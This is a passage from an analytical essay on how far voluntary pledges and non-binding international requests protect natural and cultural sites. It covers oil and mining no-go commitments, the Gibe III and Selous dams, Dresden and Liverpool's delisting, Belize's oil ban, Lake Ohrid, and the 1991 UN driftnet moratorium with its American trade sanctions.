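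A company's exit therefore halts exploration only until another company is willing and licensed to take its place. Soco's departure did not change what the state wanted, and the state offered parts of the park again within seven years. No company has produced oil there since, but this is not due to the pledge alone. Fighting has made much of the region dangerous to work in, and *Virunga National Park* (UNESCO World Heritage Centre, 2024) described the park as increasingly threatened by armed conflict.

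Soco had almost nothing to lose to rivals (the *L* of the first section's inequality), because a company that gives up an oil block loses the same oil whether or not another company pumps it. Rivals therefore hardly affected Soco's decision, but they determine whether that decision protects the park. One company's pledge would protect it only if most other companies that might want the block made similar pledges.

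### No-go commitments

Many companies have made World Heritage no-go commitments, which are promises not to explore, drill or mine in any World Heritage site, and usually also to avoid damaging sites from outside. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry association, made the first in 2003 according to UNESCO, or in 2002 according to the association's president. It covers the ICMM's 24 member companies, which make up about a third of the world's metals and mining industry. Shell made its own commitment in 2003 and Total did so in 2013, according to The Independent. Eni, bp, Equinor and Tullow have since joined them.

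UNESCO has recorded nearly 2,000 companies with no-go commitments for World Heritage sites, but that figure includes banks and other companies that do not drill or mine. ICMM's president, Rohitesh Dhawan, writes in a foreword to UNESCO's 2025 study that only a small number of companies, lenders and investors outside his association have followed its example. Ipieca, the oil industry's global association, has 42 corporate members and still has no clear no-go policy, although several of the largest oil companies have their own. Small private companies, individuals and state-owned companies also hold licences in World Heritage sites, and they are less vulnerable to campaigns in London or Paris. Soco was a medium-sized company that few people had heard of before 2013.

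No outside inspector checks whether companies keep these promises. In 2022 UNESCO set out seven criteria for a good policy. A company should make a clear commitment that is binding on itself, publish it, consult UNESCO about risky projects, map its operations against World Heritage sites, assess their effects, train its staff and disclose audit results. UNESCO reviews the policies that companies send it and lists them in a public database, but companies arrange their own audits and share the results voluntarily. Investors who learn of a problem can file shareholder resolutions or sell their shares.

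Many commitments also apply only to new projects, so a company can sign one and keep an old mine. Selling the mine may not help, since the buyer might have no policy. UNESCO acknowledges that some companies may be holding claims to keep others out, though it has no documented case in a World Heritage site. ERA said something similar about Jabiluka in 2024.

### Counting licences in World Heritage sites

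In July 2025 UNESCO and its partners published a count of extractive assets, meaning mines, mining claims, existing and planned oil and gas wells, and oil and gas blocks that a state has awarded or put up for bidding. They overlaid July 2024 commercial data on more than 2.4 million assets onto the exact boundaries of 266 natural sites, including those listed for both nature and culture. They excluded closed and inactive mines, expired licences, and any claim or block that overlapped a site by one square kilometre or less.

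Of the 266 sites, 97 (36%) contained at least one asset, and almost half had one inside or within a kilometre of the boundary.

| Type of asset | Natural sites containing it | Number of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Mining claims | 58 | 344 |
| Oil and gas wells | 27 | 401 |
| Awarded oil and gas blocks | 25 | 51 |
| Blocks up for bidding | 14 | 23 |
| Mines | 10 | 13 |
| Planned wells | 0 | 0 |

Not all of the 832 assets are active, although UNESCO describes them that way. UNESCO did not filter the wells, so the 401 wells counted include some that companies abandoned long ago. The count also includes 23 blocks still up for bidding, which no company holds yet. Mining claims occur at more sites than any other kind of asset, but most claims never become mines. UNESCO cautions that some of the assets may pose no past, present or future threat. On the other hand, the count misses some assets, because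 the data on mining licences cover only 94 countries.

A similar count in 2015 found assets in 70 of 229 natural sites (30%). The increase to 36% is weak evidence that things got worse, because the list of sites had grown, the data had improved and the categories had changed. The overlap between the two counts is more informative. About three quarters of the sites with assets in 2015 (52 of 70) still had them ten years later, despite the spread of no-go commitments.

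This evidence does not show how many companies broke their promises. UNESCO did not match the assets to the companies that had made commitments, so a licence may belong to a company that never promised anything. It also did not check whether a state had granted a licence before the site joined the World Heritage List. Finding broken pledges would require comparing each owner's commitment, and its date, with what that owner did.

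For almost seventeen months after its pledge, Soco still held a block that overlapped Virunga. A count of such blocks, like UNESCO's, would have included it even though Soco was keeping its pledge. Once the licence lapsed, the block would have dropped out of the count, although the government could still offer it to another company. In 2022 the government was again offering oil blocks in the park.

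## Dams and city building at World Heritage sites

The company gave way in Virunga, although the government did not. When a government is the builder, campaigners have no company to pressure, and the World Heritage Committee is asking a state to give up something it wants for its own people. Ethiopia and Tanzania each kept building a large hydroelectric dam after the Committee asked them to stop. Authorities in Germany and Britain let Dresden and Liverpool lose their World Heritage status rather than give up building plans. Belize banned offshore oil, and its reef came off the Danger List, but Belize also had the most to lose from the activity it banned.

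### Gibe III and Lake Turkana

Lake Turkana lies in the desert of northern Kenya, and almost 90% of the water flowing into it comes from the Omo River in Ethiopia. Three national parks on the lake became a World Heritage site in 1997. In July 2006 Ethiopia began building Gibe III, a dam 243 metres high, upstream on the Omo. The African Development Bank studied the likely effects in 2010. The World Heritage Committee concluded from the study that the dam would probably lower the lake, make it saltier and end the seasonal floods.

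The World Heritage Committee (2011) urged Ethiopia that June to "immediately halt all construction" on the dam and to hand over its assessments. It cited the article of the Convention in which states promise not to deliberately damage heritage in other countries. It also encouraged the dam's lenders to withhold their money until the Committee's 2012 session, and warned that it might put Lake Turkana on the Danger List.

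The warning put little pressure on Ethiopia because the parks belong to Kenya. A listing would embarrass the Kenyan government, while Ethiopia would still get the dam. Kenya was also unlikely to press Ethiopia very hard, since the two countries had agreed to trade power.

That September, Ethiopia's foreign ministry replied in a statement reprinted in Horn Affairs' *Gibe III dam* (2011). It complained that the Committee had relied on two campaign groups, and that these had quoted a draft of the African Development Bank's study whose final version was much less alarming. The government's formal reply, *State Party Report in Response to the World Heritage Committee Decision* (2012), argued that filling the reservoir would lower the lake by two metres only if Ethiopia did it in one season. Ethiopia planned to take three years, and expected a drop of about half a metre in a lake whose level already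 varied by five or six metres a year. The government wrote that the dam was part of its effort to end poverty and that construction "will not be halted or suspended".

Some of this was reasonable, because turbines don't consume water, and a reservoir, once full, takes little from the river except by evaporation. But a dam also steadies the river's flow, which makes it easier to draw water for irrigation, and much of that water is lost to the river. Ethiopia insisted that irrigation was not part of the project. By 2018, the Committee was naming the Kuraz sugar scheme among the other changes affecting the lake's water, IDN-InDepthNews (2018) reported.

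In 2012 IUCN, the Committee's adviser on natural sites, recommended putting Lake Turkana on the Danger List. The Committee repeated its request for a halt but put off the listing until a mission had visited Ethiopia, according to International Rivers' *World Heritage Committee Decisions in 2012*. The Committee set no deadline for the visit, so Ethiopia could delay the listing by not inviting the mission.

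Ethiopia began filling the reservoir in January 2015 and inaugurated the dam in December 2016. The Committee did not put Lake Turkana on the Danger List until 28 June 2018, by which time construction was over, so the Committee could hardly have asked for a halt. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Ethiopian dam endangers Kenya's Lake Turkana* reported IUCN as saying that water levels downstream had fallen rapidly since the filling began. The Kenyan conservationist Richard Leakey welcomed the attention but doubted that UNESCO could do anything for the lake, according to AFP's *Kenya's Lake Turkana put on World Heritage danger list* (2018).

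In 2011 Ethiopia's water minister expected to finish the dam in 2013. It opened about three years late, but the government had refused to pause construction, so the World Heritage Committee's request probably didn't cause the delay. Funding problems are a more likely cause.

### Who paid for Gibe III

The Committee's appeal to lenders was more likely to succeed than its appeal to Ethiopia, which had started building without foreign finance. BankTrack, a group that campaigns on bank lending, reports that JPMorgan Chase and SACE, Italy's export credit agency, refused to finance the dam in 2008. The World Bank evaluated the dam but did not finance it. In July 2010 the African Development Bank and the European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending arm, withdrew.

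Chinese state-owned banks replaced them. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) lent $470 million for turbines and steelwork, out of a total cost of $1.75 billion, according to *ICBC provides $470 million buyer's credit loan for 1870MW Gilgel Gibe III*, a record kept by AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending. China Eximbank lent about $200 million more for the transmission line. Ethiopia's power company and central bank reportedly paid for other parts of the dam.

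Campaigners and the European Investment Bank disagree about why the bank withdrew. Bankwatch, another campaign group, attributes the withdrawal to social and environmental risks. It adds that the no-bid construction contract broke the bank's procurement rules, and that an Ethiopian official allegedly told the bank it could "go to hell". The European Investment Bank (2010) said it withdrew because Ethiopia had found other finance, not because of the results of the bank's preliminary studies.

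The dates fit the bank's account, since ICBC signed its loan on 30 June 2010, just before the other two banks withdrew. But Ethiopia had been looking for money for four years by then, and a bank with no doubts would probably have lent sooner. The European Investment Bank was still arranging studies of the effect on Lake Turkana when it withdrew. So its standards may have delayed the money, and perhaps the dam, without stopping either.

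All this happened a year before the Committee asked lenders to wait. The request may still have reached ICBC before it paid out any of the loan, because Ethiopian government records cited by AidData date the first payment to January 2012, six months after the request. Those records can't be entirely right, since the payments in them add up to more than three times the loan. The Committee had also written to the Chinese government, but ICBC continued to pay out the loan.

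The banks that stayed away were applying what the first section calls institutional pressure, and it failed because one willing lender was enough. When a single bank refuses, a competitor makes the loan instead, so the borrower loses little. If the Chinese banks had also refused, Ethiopia would have had to find well over half a billion dollars elsewhere.

### The Julius Nyerere dam in the Selous

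Tanzania built a dam inside the Selous Game Reserve, which is larger than Switzerland and joined the World Heritage List in 1982. The World Heritage Committee put the reserve on the Danger List in 2014, after poachers had killed a large share of its elephants. The government had wanted to dam the Rufiji River at Stiegler's Gorge since the 1970s but had lacked the money.

In 2012 the Committee agreed to cut about 40,000 hectares out of the site for a uranium mine, and Tanzania promised in return not to develop anything else in the reserve or its buffer zone without the Committee's prior approval. The Tanzania Wildlife Management Authority's *A Report on State of Conservation of Selous Game Reserve* (2019) acknowledged this promise but called it "in line with the previous government priorities". The new government wanted to industrialize, and aimed to raise generating capacity from about 1,450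 megawatts (MW) to 5,000 MW by 2025.

The Committee's requests became firmer over time, as IUCN's *Selous Game Reserve* (2025) recounts. In 2017 it asked Tanzania to consider other sources of power. In 2018 it asked that no logging or other work take place until Tanzania had completed a strategic environmental assessment of the whole river basin. That December the government signed a contract worth about US$2.9 billion with two Egyptian companies, Arab Contractors and Elsewedy Electric. The government's consultant began the assessment the following month. The wildlife authority said that waiting for the results would not have matched the project's pace.

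In 2019 the Committee strongly urged Tanzania to "immediately halt all activities" and warned that the damage could meet the conditions for removing the site from the World Heritage List. Tanzania continued the project. It reduced the area of forest it planned to clear from 143,638 hectares to 91,400, but attributed this to a redesign. Independent reviewers judged both of its environmental assessments inadequate.

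In 2021, UNESCO's World Heritage Centre and IUCN recommended removing the Selous Game Reserve from the World Heritage List. Uganda proposed an amendment to keep it listed, and most committee members opposed removal, some of them congratulating Tanzania on its conservation work, according to Transrivers' *Natural Heritage Receives a Major Blow*. China chaired the meeting. Before the vote, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency had objected in *Tanzania's famed Selous Game Reserve must be stripped of prestigious World Heritage* that committee members China and Egypt had considerable commercial interests in the dam.

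Tanzania began filling the reservoir in December 2022, and the dam was fully operating by April 2025. The mission that the Committee had been requesting since 2018 had still not taken place by October 2025. Ignoring the Committee for eight years evidently did little harm to Tanzania's standing within it. In July 2026 Tanzania became chair of the Committee's African Group, according to *UNESCO honours Tanzania to chair its Heritage Committee for Africa* (Said, 2026).

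Tanzania did act on poaching, which the Committee had also asked it to stop. The wildlife authority reports that patrols found 131 poached elephants in 2013/14 and five in 2017/18. These are the government's own figures, and fewer elephants were left to poach. But a 2022 aerial census found most large mammal populations stable, and IUCN credits the government's measures. The site was on the Danger List throughout, so the strength of the sanction can't explain why the government followed one request and refused the other. Tanzania wanted live elephants for its tourism and hunting businesses, and a German development bank helped pay to protect them. It also wanted the dam, and no one offered it another source of 2,100 MW.

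### What the dams were worth

| | Gibe III | Julius Nyerere |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,870 MW | about 2,100 MW |
| Compared with the country's other power plants | 79% of their capacity | about 145% of their capacity in 2019 |
| Cost | about $1.75 billion | about $2.9 billion |
| Main finance | ICBC, China Eximbank and Ethiopian public bodies | Tanzania's own budget |
| First request to stop work | 2011 | 2018 |
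| Fully open | December 2016 | April 2025 |
| The Committee's strongest response | Danger listing of Kenya's parks, 2018 | proposal to remove the site, rejected in 2021 |

A dam's capacity overstates the electricity it produces, because rivers run low in dry seasons. Even so, Gibe III added almost four-fifths to Ethiopia's other generating capacity, and Tanzania's dam could more than double the country's total. Both governments were also offering electricity to populations in which many people had none. Any embarrassment seems unlikely to outweigh these benefits.

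Tanzania also paid for the dam from its own budget, so the Committee had no foreign lender to write to, an approach that might have worked in Ethiopia. Self-funding made the dam expensive for Tanzania, but it left the project exposed to little except damage to the country's reputation.

A smaller request might have worked better in both places. The Committee could have focused on how slowly Ethiopia filled the reservoir, for example, or on releasing enough water to imitate the natural floods. Ethiopia claimed to be planning both already, so agreeing would have required little change, and the Committee would have had a specific promise to check. A smaller request was less feasible inside the Selous, because the Committee holds that no large reservoir is compatible with World Heritage status.

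### Removal from the List: Dresden and Liverpool

The Committee's sanction of last resort is to remove a site from the World Heritage List. Before Dresden, it had removed only one, an oryx sanctuary in Oman. Dresden's stretch of the Elbe valley joined the list in 2004. Two years later, the Committee put it on the Danger List because of plans for a four-lane bridge, and it later suggested a tunnel instead.

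Dresden's voters had approved the bridge by about two to one in a 2005 referendum. The city council became reluctant to build once World Heritage status was at stake, but Saxony's state authorities insisted on carrying out the result, and the courts backed them. The legally binding local referendum therefore overrode the World Heritage Committee's non-binding request. The Committee removed the valley from the List in June 2009, and the bridge opened in 2013.

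Liverpool's docks also joined the World Heritage List in 2004. The Committee put them on the Danger List in 2012 because of Liverpool Waters, a plan, valued by its developer at £5.5 billion, to build offices, flats and towers on derelict dockland. The Committee asked for a moratorium on new buildings, but the city kept granting planning permission, including for a football stadium in an old dock. In July 2021 the Committee removed the site from the World Heritage List because of "the irreversible loss of attributes" that had qualified it for listing, according to China Daily's *UNESCO inscribes 34 new properties on World Heritage List*. The city's leaders objected to the decision but did not cancel the stadium, which opened in 2025.

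Neither Liverpool nor Dresden wanted to be removed from the List. Liverpool wanted both the title and the construction, and chose the construction when it had to. In Dresden, the state and the courts chose construction despite the council's doubts. When a refusal to stop building leads to removal, the Committee also loses its influence over the site because it has nothing left to withhold.

The Committee removed Liverpool from the World Heritage List in the same week that it decided to keep the Selous on it. A reservoir in the middle of a wildlife reserve is surely at least as destructive as a stadium in a dock, so the severity of the damage can't explain the difference. Tanzania had more support among the members than the UK did. A government that expects its allies to block a removal will take the threat less seriously.

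### Belize's reef

In June 2018, at the same session where it added Lake Turkana to the Danger List, the Committee removed the Belize Barrier Reef. The reef had been on the list since 2009, at first because developers were cutting down mangroves and buying land inside the site. The government had also issued contracts for offshore oil exploration, which became the main dispute.

Most of the pressure came from inside Belize. In 2011 campaigners collected signatures for a national referendum on offshore drilling, but officials rejected so many that the petition failed. The campaigners then held an unofficial vote in early 2012. Nearly 30,000 people took part, in a country of well under 400,000, and about 96% of them opposed drilling. Supporters of drilling had little reason to vote in a poll run by its opponents, so the percentage means less than the turnout. In 2013 the campaigners persuaded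 Belize's Supreme Court to void the offshore contracts, partly because no one had assessed the environmental effects.

In October 2016 the government still allowed a seismic survey close to the reef, but suspended it within days after an outcry. Parliament banned oil operations in all of Belize's waters in December 2017. The Committee removed the reef from the Danger List six months later, citing the ban and new protection for mangroves.

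Belize had unusually good reasons to agree. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, estimated that tourism connected with reefs and mangroves brought in 12 to 15% of national income in 2007. Fishing also depended on the reef. Belize had a little oil on land but had never found a commercial field offshore. A ban therefore meant giving up the chance of finding one to protect an industry that already employed many voters.

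The harm that an actor would itself suffer, *H* in the first section's inequality, was nearly absent from the dam cases. The people who fish Lake Turkana are mostly Kenyans, who do not vote in Ethiopia. In Belize, by contrast, hotel owners, guides and fishermen would themselves have been harmed by an oil spill, and they could take their own government to court.

The Danger listing helped. Campaigners could cite it, and the government could present removal from the list as a reward that tourists would notice. The Committee's conditions also gave both sides a fixed list of steps for the government to take. But Belize relied on its reef for income and might well have banned drilling without the listing, perhaps some years later. The case is good evidence that a request can succeed where powerful people in the country already want the same thing, but much weaker evidence that a request can create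 that demand.

### Lake Ohrid and the threat that keeps moving

When the Committee met in Busan, South Korea, in July 2026, its hardest decision about uncontrolled building concerned Lake Ohrid, which North Macedonia shares with Albania. Missions had visited in 2017, 2020 and 2024 and called for changes. The draft decision for Busan would have put the region on the Danger List at once. According to Nezavisen's *Охрид на чекор да биде прогласен за загрозено културно наследство*, the draft included requests for North Macedonia to remove illegal buildings and to stop approving local development plans outside settlements until it had assessed their combined effects. It also repeated a request to halt the Gorica 3 building complex.

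The Committee had already given the two countries two more years in 2021, and in 2025 it gave them another year after North Macedonia submitted an amendment. Thirty-nine campaign groups protested that "UNESCO just rewarded two decades of inaction", according to Gazeta Tema's *UNESCO delays endangered listing for Ohrid, NGOs outraged* (2025). In Busan, Committee members again adopted an amendment that struck out the proposed endangered listing. North Macedonia now has until 2030 to carry out the recommendations, according to BTA's *North Macedonia Gets UNESCO Extension to Prevent Ohrid Region Being Added*, though other reports put the deadline in 2031.

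North Macedonia's foreign minister, Timčo Mucunski, called the result a diplomatic success and described how his ministry and the embassy in Paris had won over member states (Buci, 2026, *Mucunski*). So the government did fear the listing, much as Australia had in 1999. But it could avoid the listing either by demolishing buildings that belonged to its own voters or by persuading other governments, which was much easier.

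The demolitions have hardly begun. State auditors counted 4,847 illegal buildings in Ohrid, and final demolition orders covered 456 of them, but the authorities had not carried out any of those orders, according to Denar's *Охрид доби 5 години од УНЕСКО*. North Macedonia's own law already required these demolitions, so the Committee was partly asking the government to enforce it. The government says it has strengthened its plans and will deal with illegal construction in the coming years. It may, but each postponement gives owners another reason to think their buildings are safe.

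The Committee added only three existing sites to the Danger List in Busan. Tyre in Lebanon and Chersonese in Russian-occupied Crimea were in war zones, and the third was the historic centre of Paramaribo in Suriname. Russia's Lake Baikal had also been a candidate, partly because of tourist development and weaker legal protection, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UNESCO weighs endangered status for threatened sites*, but the Committee did not add it. The Committee also removed Vienna from the Danger List, where it had been since 2017 because of a planned high-rise, according to UNESCO's announcement in EIN Presswire's *UNESCO World Heritage*.

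We can't use these disputes to estimate how often the Committee's requests succeed. Journalists and campaigners write about open quarrels, and a ministry that quietly moves a road gets little coverage. Comparing sites on the Danger List with other World Heritage sites would mislead too, since the Committee is supposed to list the sites in the worst condition. A better study would take every site that the advisers recommended for the Danger List and compare the ones the Committee listed with the ones it didn't. Venice and Australia's Great Barrier Reef, both spared in 2021, would be in the second group with Ohrid. This comparison would still be flawed, because states that avoid listing tend to be richer or have more allies, which could affect what happens to their sites afterwards.

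### The towers near Jongmyo

In July 2026 the host country had its own dispute over Jongmyo, a Confucian royal shrine in central Seoul. The city has raised the height limit for a redevelopment area nearby, a change landowners welcomed. The Korea Heritage Service, a national agency, thinks tall buildings would spoil the shrine's setting, and it has joined UNESCO in asking for a heritage impact assessment before anything is built. The city and the residents who support the project object to the assessment, Jin reports.

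Asking for an assessment is a modest request compared with asking for a dam to be cancelled. It would delay the developers by some months and might lead to a lower building rather than no building. But an assessment can also go against the developers, and Seoul's landowners have more to gain from extra storeys than from the shrine's international standing.

South Korea's national government already agrees with UNESCO about the towers, whereas the governments of Ethiopia and Tanzania opposed it over their dams. The Committee can address only the national government, but the decision about the towers begins with the city of Seoul. A national government can change the law or take a city to court. Dresden's bridge went ahead because binding domestic law favoured the builders, and the same kind of law could stop the towers if the Korean government is willing to use it against the capital's landowners.

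## The United Nations moratorium on high-seas driftnets

In December 1991 the UN General Assembly called for an end to fishing with large driftnets on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's 200-mile zone. It could not force anyone to comply. A year later Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which ran the main driftnet fleets in the North Pacific, had stopped, and their licensed fleets have never returned. The driftnet countries risked losing the American market for their fish, whereas Ethiopia and Tanzania risked little more than embarrassment when they refused the World Heritage Committee.

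### The nets and the fleets

A driftnet hangs from floats like a curtain and moves with the wind and current, entangling fish that swim into it. Japanese salmon fishermen, who were losing access to American and Soviet waters, began driftnetting for squid on the high seas in the late 1970s. Korean and Taiwanese ships soon followed. Other Japanese and Taiwanese ships used nets with a wider mesh to catch tuna and billfish. A single ship could set 40 kilometres of net at a time, according to *Economic Effects of the United Nations Moratorium on High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (Huppert and Mittleman, 1993), which draws on interviews with officials and vessel owners in all three countries as the fishery was closing.

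| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Pacific squid driftnet vessels, 1990 | 457 | 157 | 138 | 752 |
| Driftnet vessels, 1991 | 454 | 142 | 223 | 819 |
| Value of the catch, 1991 | $372m | $106m | $306m | $785m |
| Crew, 1991 | 7,264 | 3,550 | 5,575 | 16,389 |

Taiwan's 1991 figure includes 113 ships in the Indian Ocean, and its crew number is an estimate based on Korean ships. The Japanese vessel counts cover only squid licences.

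The value of the catch overstates what the owners stood to lose. Huppert and Mittleman found two sets of accounts for a typical Japanese squid vessel, one showing a yearly profit of about $40,000 and the other a loss of about $105,000. The crews and the ports where factories processed the squid had more at stake. Japan's industry put the total loss from a ban at $770 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Argue Against Ban on Drift Nets*.

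Opponents objected mainly to the by-catch, the animals that fishermen catch unintentionally. NOAA Fisheries' *High-Seas Driftnet Fisheries of Japan, Korea and Taiwan* records that scientific observers from Japan, Canada and the United States sailed on some of the Japanese squid ships in 1990 and 1991, and that similar programmes covered the Korean and Taiwanese fleets. In 1990 a tenth of Japan's ships killed 1,758 whales and dolphins, 30,464 seabirds, 81,956 blue sharks, 253,288 tuna and more than three million other fish. If those ships were typical, the whole Japanese fleet killed more than 17,000 whales and dolphins that year.

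These numbers don't show how much the nets harmed any species, because that also depends on how many animals there were and how fast they bred. Later estimates suggest that the fleets were catching squid at about a sustainable rate. So the fishermen were not obviously ruining their own fishery, and most of the harm fell on animals they had no stake in.

### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly (1989), in *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225*, recommended a moratorium on all large driftnets on the high seas by 30 June 1992. It called for their use in the South Pacific to end by 1 July 1991 and for an immediate end to expansion everywhere else. But a region could be exempted if the countries concerned jointly produced a "statistically sound analysis" and adopted measures that prevented unacceptable harm.

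Japan supported this resolution. All three governments thought good data would save the fishery, according to Huppert and Mittleman, and they paid for observers to collect it. They misjudged what the data would have to show, because their opponents wanted proof that the nets did no unacceptable harm, and a count of dead dolphins could hardly provide that.

In October 1991 Japan circulated a draft resolution that asked for more study. On 20 December the Assembly instead adopted a much stricter text without a vote, Resolution 46/215, *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (UN General Assembly, 1991). The resolution called on everyone to halve their driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and to put a global moratorium fully into effect by 31 December 1992, with no exception for well-managed regions. The Assembly's stated reason was that reviewers of the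 evidence had "failed to conclude" that driftnets had no adverse impact.

Yeong Gong, a Korean fisheries scientist who worked on the data programme, complained with some justification that the countries behind the ban did not apply this standard to their own fisheries. Japan's fisheries association noted that Californian fishermen also used gillnets, and blamed them for drowning thousands of sea lions a year. Burke, Freeberg and Miles (1994), in *United-Nations Resolutions on Driftnet Fishing*, also considered the two resolutions flawed and an unsustainable precedent for managing fisheries. The request was about as demanding as a request can be, since it asked three countries to close an entire fishery on disputed evidence.

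Neither resolution was binding, so member states had to enforce them through their own laws, as Salem Press' *Great Events from History* explains. Taiwan was not a UN member, and South Korea had joined only three months before the 1991 vote.

### What the fleets did

Driftnet fleets withdrew first from the South Pacific, Japan's in 1990 and Taiwan's in July 1991. The island states there had agreed a treaty against long driftnets in 1989, and Japan said it was responding to their concerns about albacore tuna, not admitting that driftnets were destroying marine life. Some of the fishing may have moved elsewhere. In 1991 the General Assembly complained of attempts to expand driftnetting in the Indian Ocean, where Taiwan had more than a hundred ships. A worldwide moratorium covered all the high seas, so ships could not avoid it by moving to another ocean.

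In 1992 Taiwan cut its driftnet fleet from 223 ships to 95 and South Korea cut its own from 142 to 105, while Japan still licensed 426 squid ships, down from 454. Japan probably did not halve its fishing by June as the Assembly had asked, though it could have met some of the target with shorter nets or smaller fishing areas. All three countries met the more important deadline and suspended driftnetting in the North Pacific that December.

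Some of the ships kept fishing. Huppert and Mittleman expected owners to scrap 468 of the 819 and about 90 Korean ships to switch to jigging (catching squid on lines of hooks), mostly off South America. They expected about 90 Taiwanese ships to switch to longlines, which carry thousands of baited hooks and also kill seabirds and sharks. Driftnets remained legal inside national waters, so some Japanese boats could still hope to buy salmon quotas from Russia.

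Compliance was less complete elsewhere. In 1994 the General Assembly welcomed "substantial progress", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*, but a year later the Assembly expressed deep concern about continuing breaches and urged governments to impose sanctions. The European Community limited its vessels' driftnets to 2.5 kilometres in 1992, but the European Union banned them for tuna, swordfish and similar species only from 2002. Italy had hundreds of driftnet boats in the Mediterranean, and many kept using illegal nets. In 2009 the EU's highest court found that France and Italy had failed to enforce the rules properly.

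Some illegal driftnetting continues on the high seas. Canadian aircraft have patrolled the North Pacific for it since 1993. The NOAA Fisheries page *Annual Driftnet Reports to Congress* still refers to the "continued widespread use" of large driftnets but gives no count. The American agency's 2026 *Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch* identified six nations for illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing between 2022 and 2024, but that category covers far more than driftnets. Today's illegal driftnet fleet is probably much smaller than the old fleets, because hundreds of ships landing squid and tuna every year would be hard to hide.

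### The American threat

The United States had been able to punish foreign fishing fleets since 1971, when Congress passed the Pelly Amendment. It lets a president restrict imports from a country that undermines an international agreement to conserve fish, as Duff describes in *Recent Applications of United States Laws to Conserve Marine Species Worldwide*. The president does not have to act, and the other country usually gives way first. In June 1991, for example, Japan agreed to phase out its imports of hawksbill turtles after an American threat.

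Two months later, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher certified that Taiwan and South Korea had broken their 1989 driftnet agreements with the United States. Satellite tracking had detected 21 Taiwanese and 17 South Korean ships as far as 75 nautical miles north of the legal boundary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Penalize S. Korea, Taiwan Over Drift-Net Use* (1991). President Bush then had 60 days to decide on sanctions, and in October he postponed the decision for another 90.

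A ban on seafood imports would have been expensive for both countries.

| | Fish products sold to the United States, 1990 | Driftnet catch, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $334.7m | $106m |
| Taiwan | $363.3m | $306m |

South Korea would have put about three dollars of exports at risk for every dollar of driftnet catch. Taiwan's exports at risk were closer in value to its driftnet catch, and some of the tuna it sold to the United States may have been caught with driftnets. But the US president could extend the sanctions to other products, and both countries sold the United States far more in manufactured goods than in fish.

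Congress wanted to take the decision away from the president. At the start of August 1991 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would have required him to ban seafood from any country that did not comply with the UN resolution then in force. A version of it became law on 2 November 1992, eight weeks before the global moratorium was due. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Denial of port privileges and sanctions for high seas large-scale driftnet fishing*, and it works in stages:

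1. The commerce secretary publishes a list of nations with large driftnets on the high seas, and the United States closes its ports to their driftnet ships.
2. By 10 January 1993, the secretary identifies every nation still using the nets. The president must then ban imports of its fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment.
3. If the ban hasn't worked within six months, or the nation has retaliated, the secretary certifies this to the president, who may restrict its other products.

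A nation identified after that first date gets up to 90 days of talks before any import ban. The three Asian fleets faced the earlier deadline and had no grace period. If their ships had still been fishing in the second week of January 1993, the import ban would have followed more or less automatically.

### Paying the owners

The three governments also paid owners to give up their ships. Japan offered about $1 million for each large vessel, although a good driftnet ship was worth only about $325,000 on the international market, a price the coming ban had presumably lowered. None of the money went to the crews. Taiwan offered up to $200,000, either to buy a ship or as a cheap loan to convert it, and sank most of the ships it bought to make artificial reefs. South Korea offered about $50,000, while owners there demanded $1 million and said that scrapping a ship could alone cost $60,000.

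Compensation greatly affected what happened to the ships. Huppert and Mittleman expected owners to scrap 83% of the Japanese fleet but only 21% of the Korean one. Compensation explains much less about why driftnetting stopped, because the Koreans stopped on the same date as the Japanese with about a twentieth of the money. Still, Japan's fishermen were well organised and had influence in the ruling party, so the government might have found it much harder to accept the moratorium without paying them.

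### The resolution or the threat

One explanation for the halt is that the General Assembly set a common standard and a common date. Huppert and Mittleman report that the governments decided to phase out their fleets only after the December 1991 resolution. Japan is the best evidence for this explanation, because it stopped on time even though it had the most valuable catch of the three and the United States had not certified it for sanctions that summer. A common date also meant that no country had to fear the other two would take the squid it left behind, which is the *L* in the first section's inequality.

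The other explanation is that the trade threats stopped the fleets and the resolution only specified what the United States wanted. Taiwan's case fits this explanation best. It began buying back driftnet ships in July 1990, well before the strict resolution and before either of the others. A Taiwanese fisheries official told Huppert and Mittleman that the United States had pressed Taiwan harder because it was outside the UN. The resolution also owed much to American pressure, since the Bush administration lobbied hard for it.

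The 1989 resolution was just as non-binding and had no automatic import ban behind it, but it is an imperfect test because the fleets still had a chance of winning an exemption between 1989 and 1991. The North Pacific squid fleet shrank only from 777 ships to 706 in those years, which doesn't show that the fleets would have ignored an unconditional request.

Italy is a more useful test of whether a common standard and date were enough to stop driftnetting. It faced the same resolution and the same American law as Japan, and the United States identified it under that law in 1996, after conservation groups had gone to court to force the issue, and again in 1999. Many Italian boats still kept using driftnets well after Japan had stopped, which suggests that the common standard and date were not enough. Italy probably sold too little fish to America for the threat of sanctions to hurt much, and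 the United States was plainly reluctant to impose them.

I think the trade threat was necessary, at least for Taiwan and South Korea, but it would probably have achieved less without the resolution. The American complaint in August 1991 was that ships had crossed a boundary, and American salmon fishermen mostly wanted foreign fleets to stop taking their fish. The United States could have settled for better policing of the boundary, as it had in 1989. The General Assembly's demand was simpler and went much further, and Congress wrote it into the 1992 act, whose findings cite the resolutions by number. In 1995 Congress also forbade American officials to sign any fishing agreement that would weaken the moratorium (U.S. Code, *Prohibition*, 1995).

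The resolution also made the threat easier to defend. In September 1991, a panel under the GATT, then the world trade agreement, had ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins. Japan and South Korea belonged to the GATT and could have brought a similar complaint, but doing so would have been awkward after they had let the General Assembly adopt the moratorium without asking for a vote.

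## The Amazon Soy Moratorium

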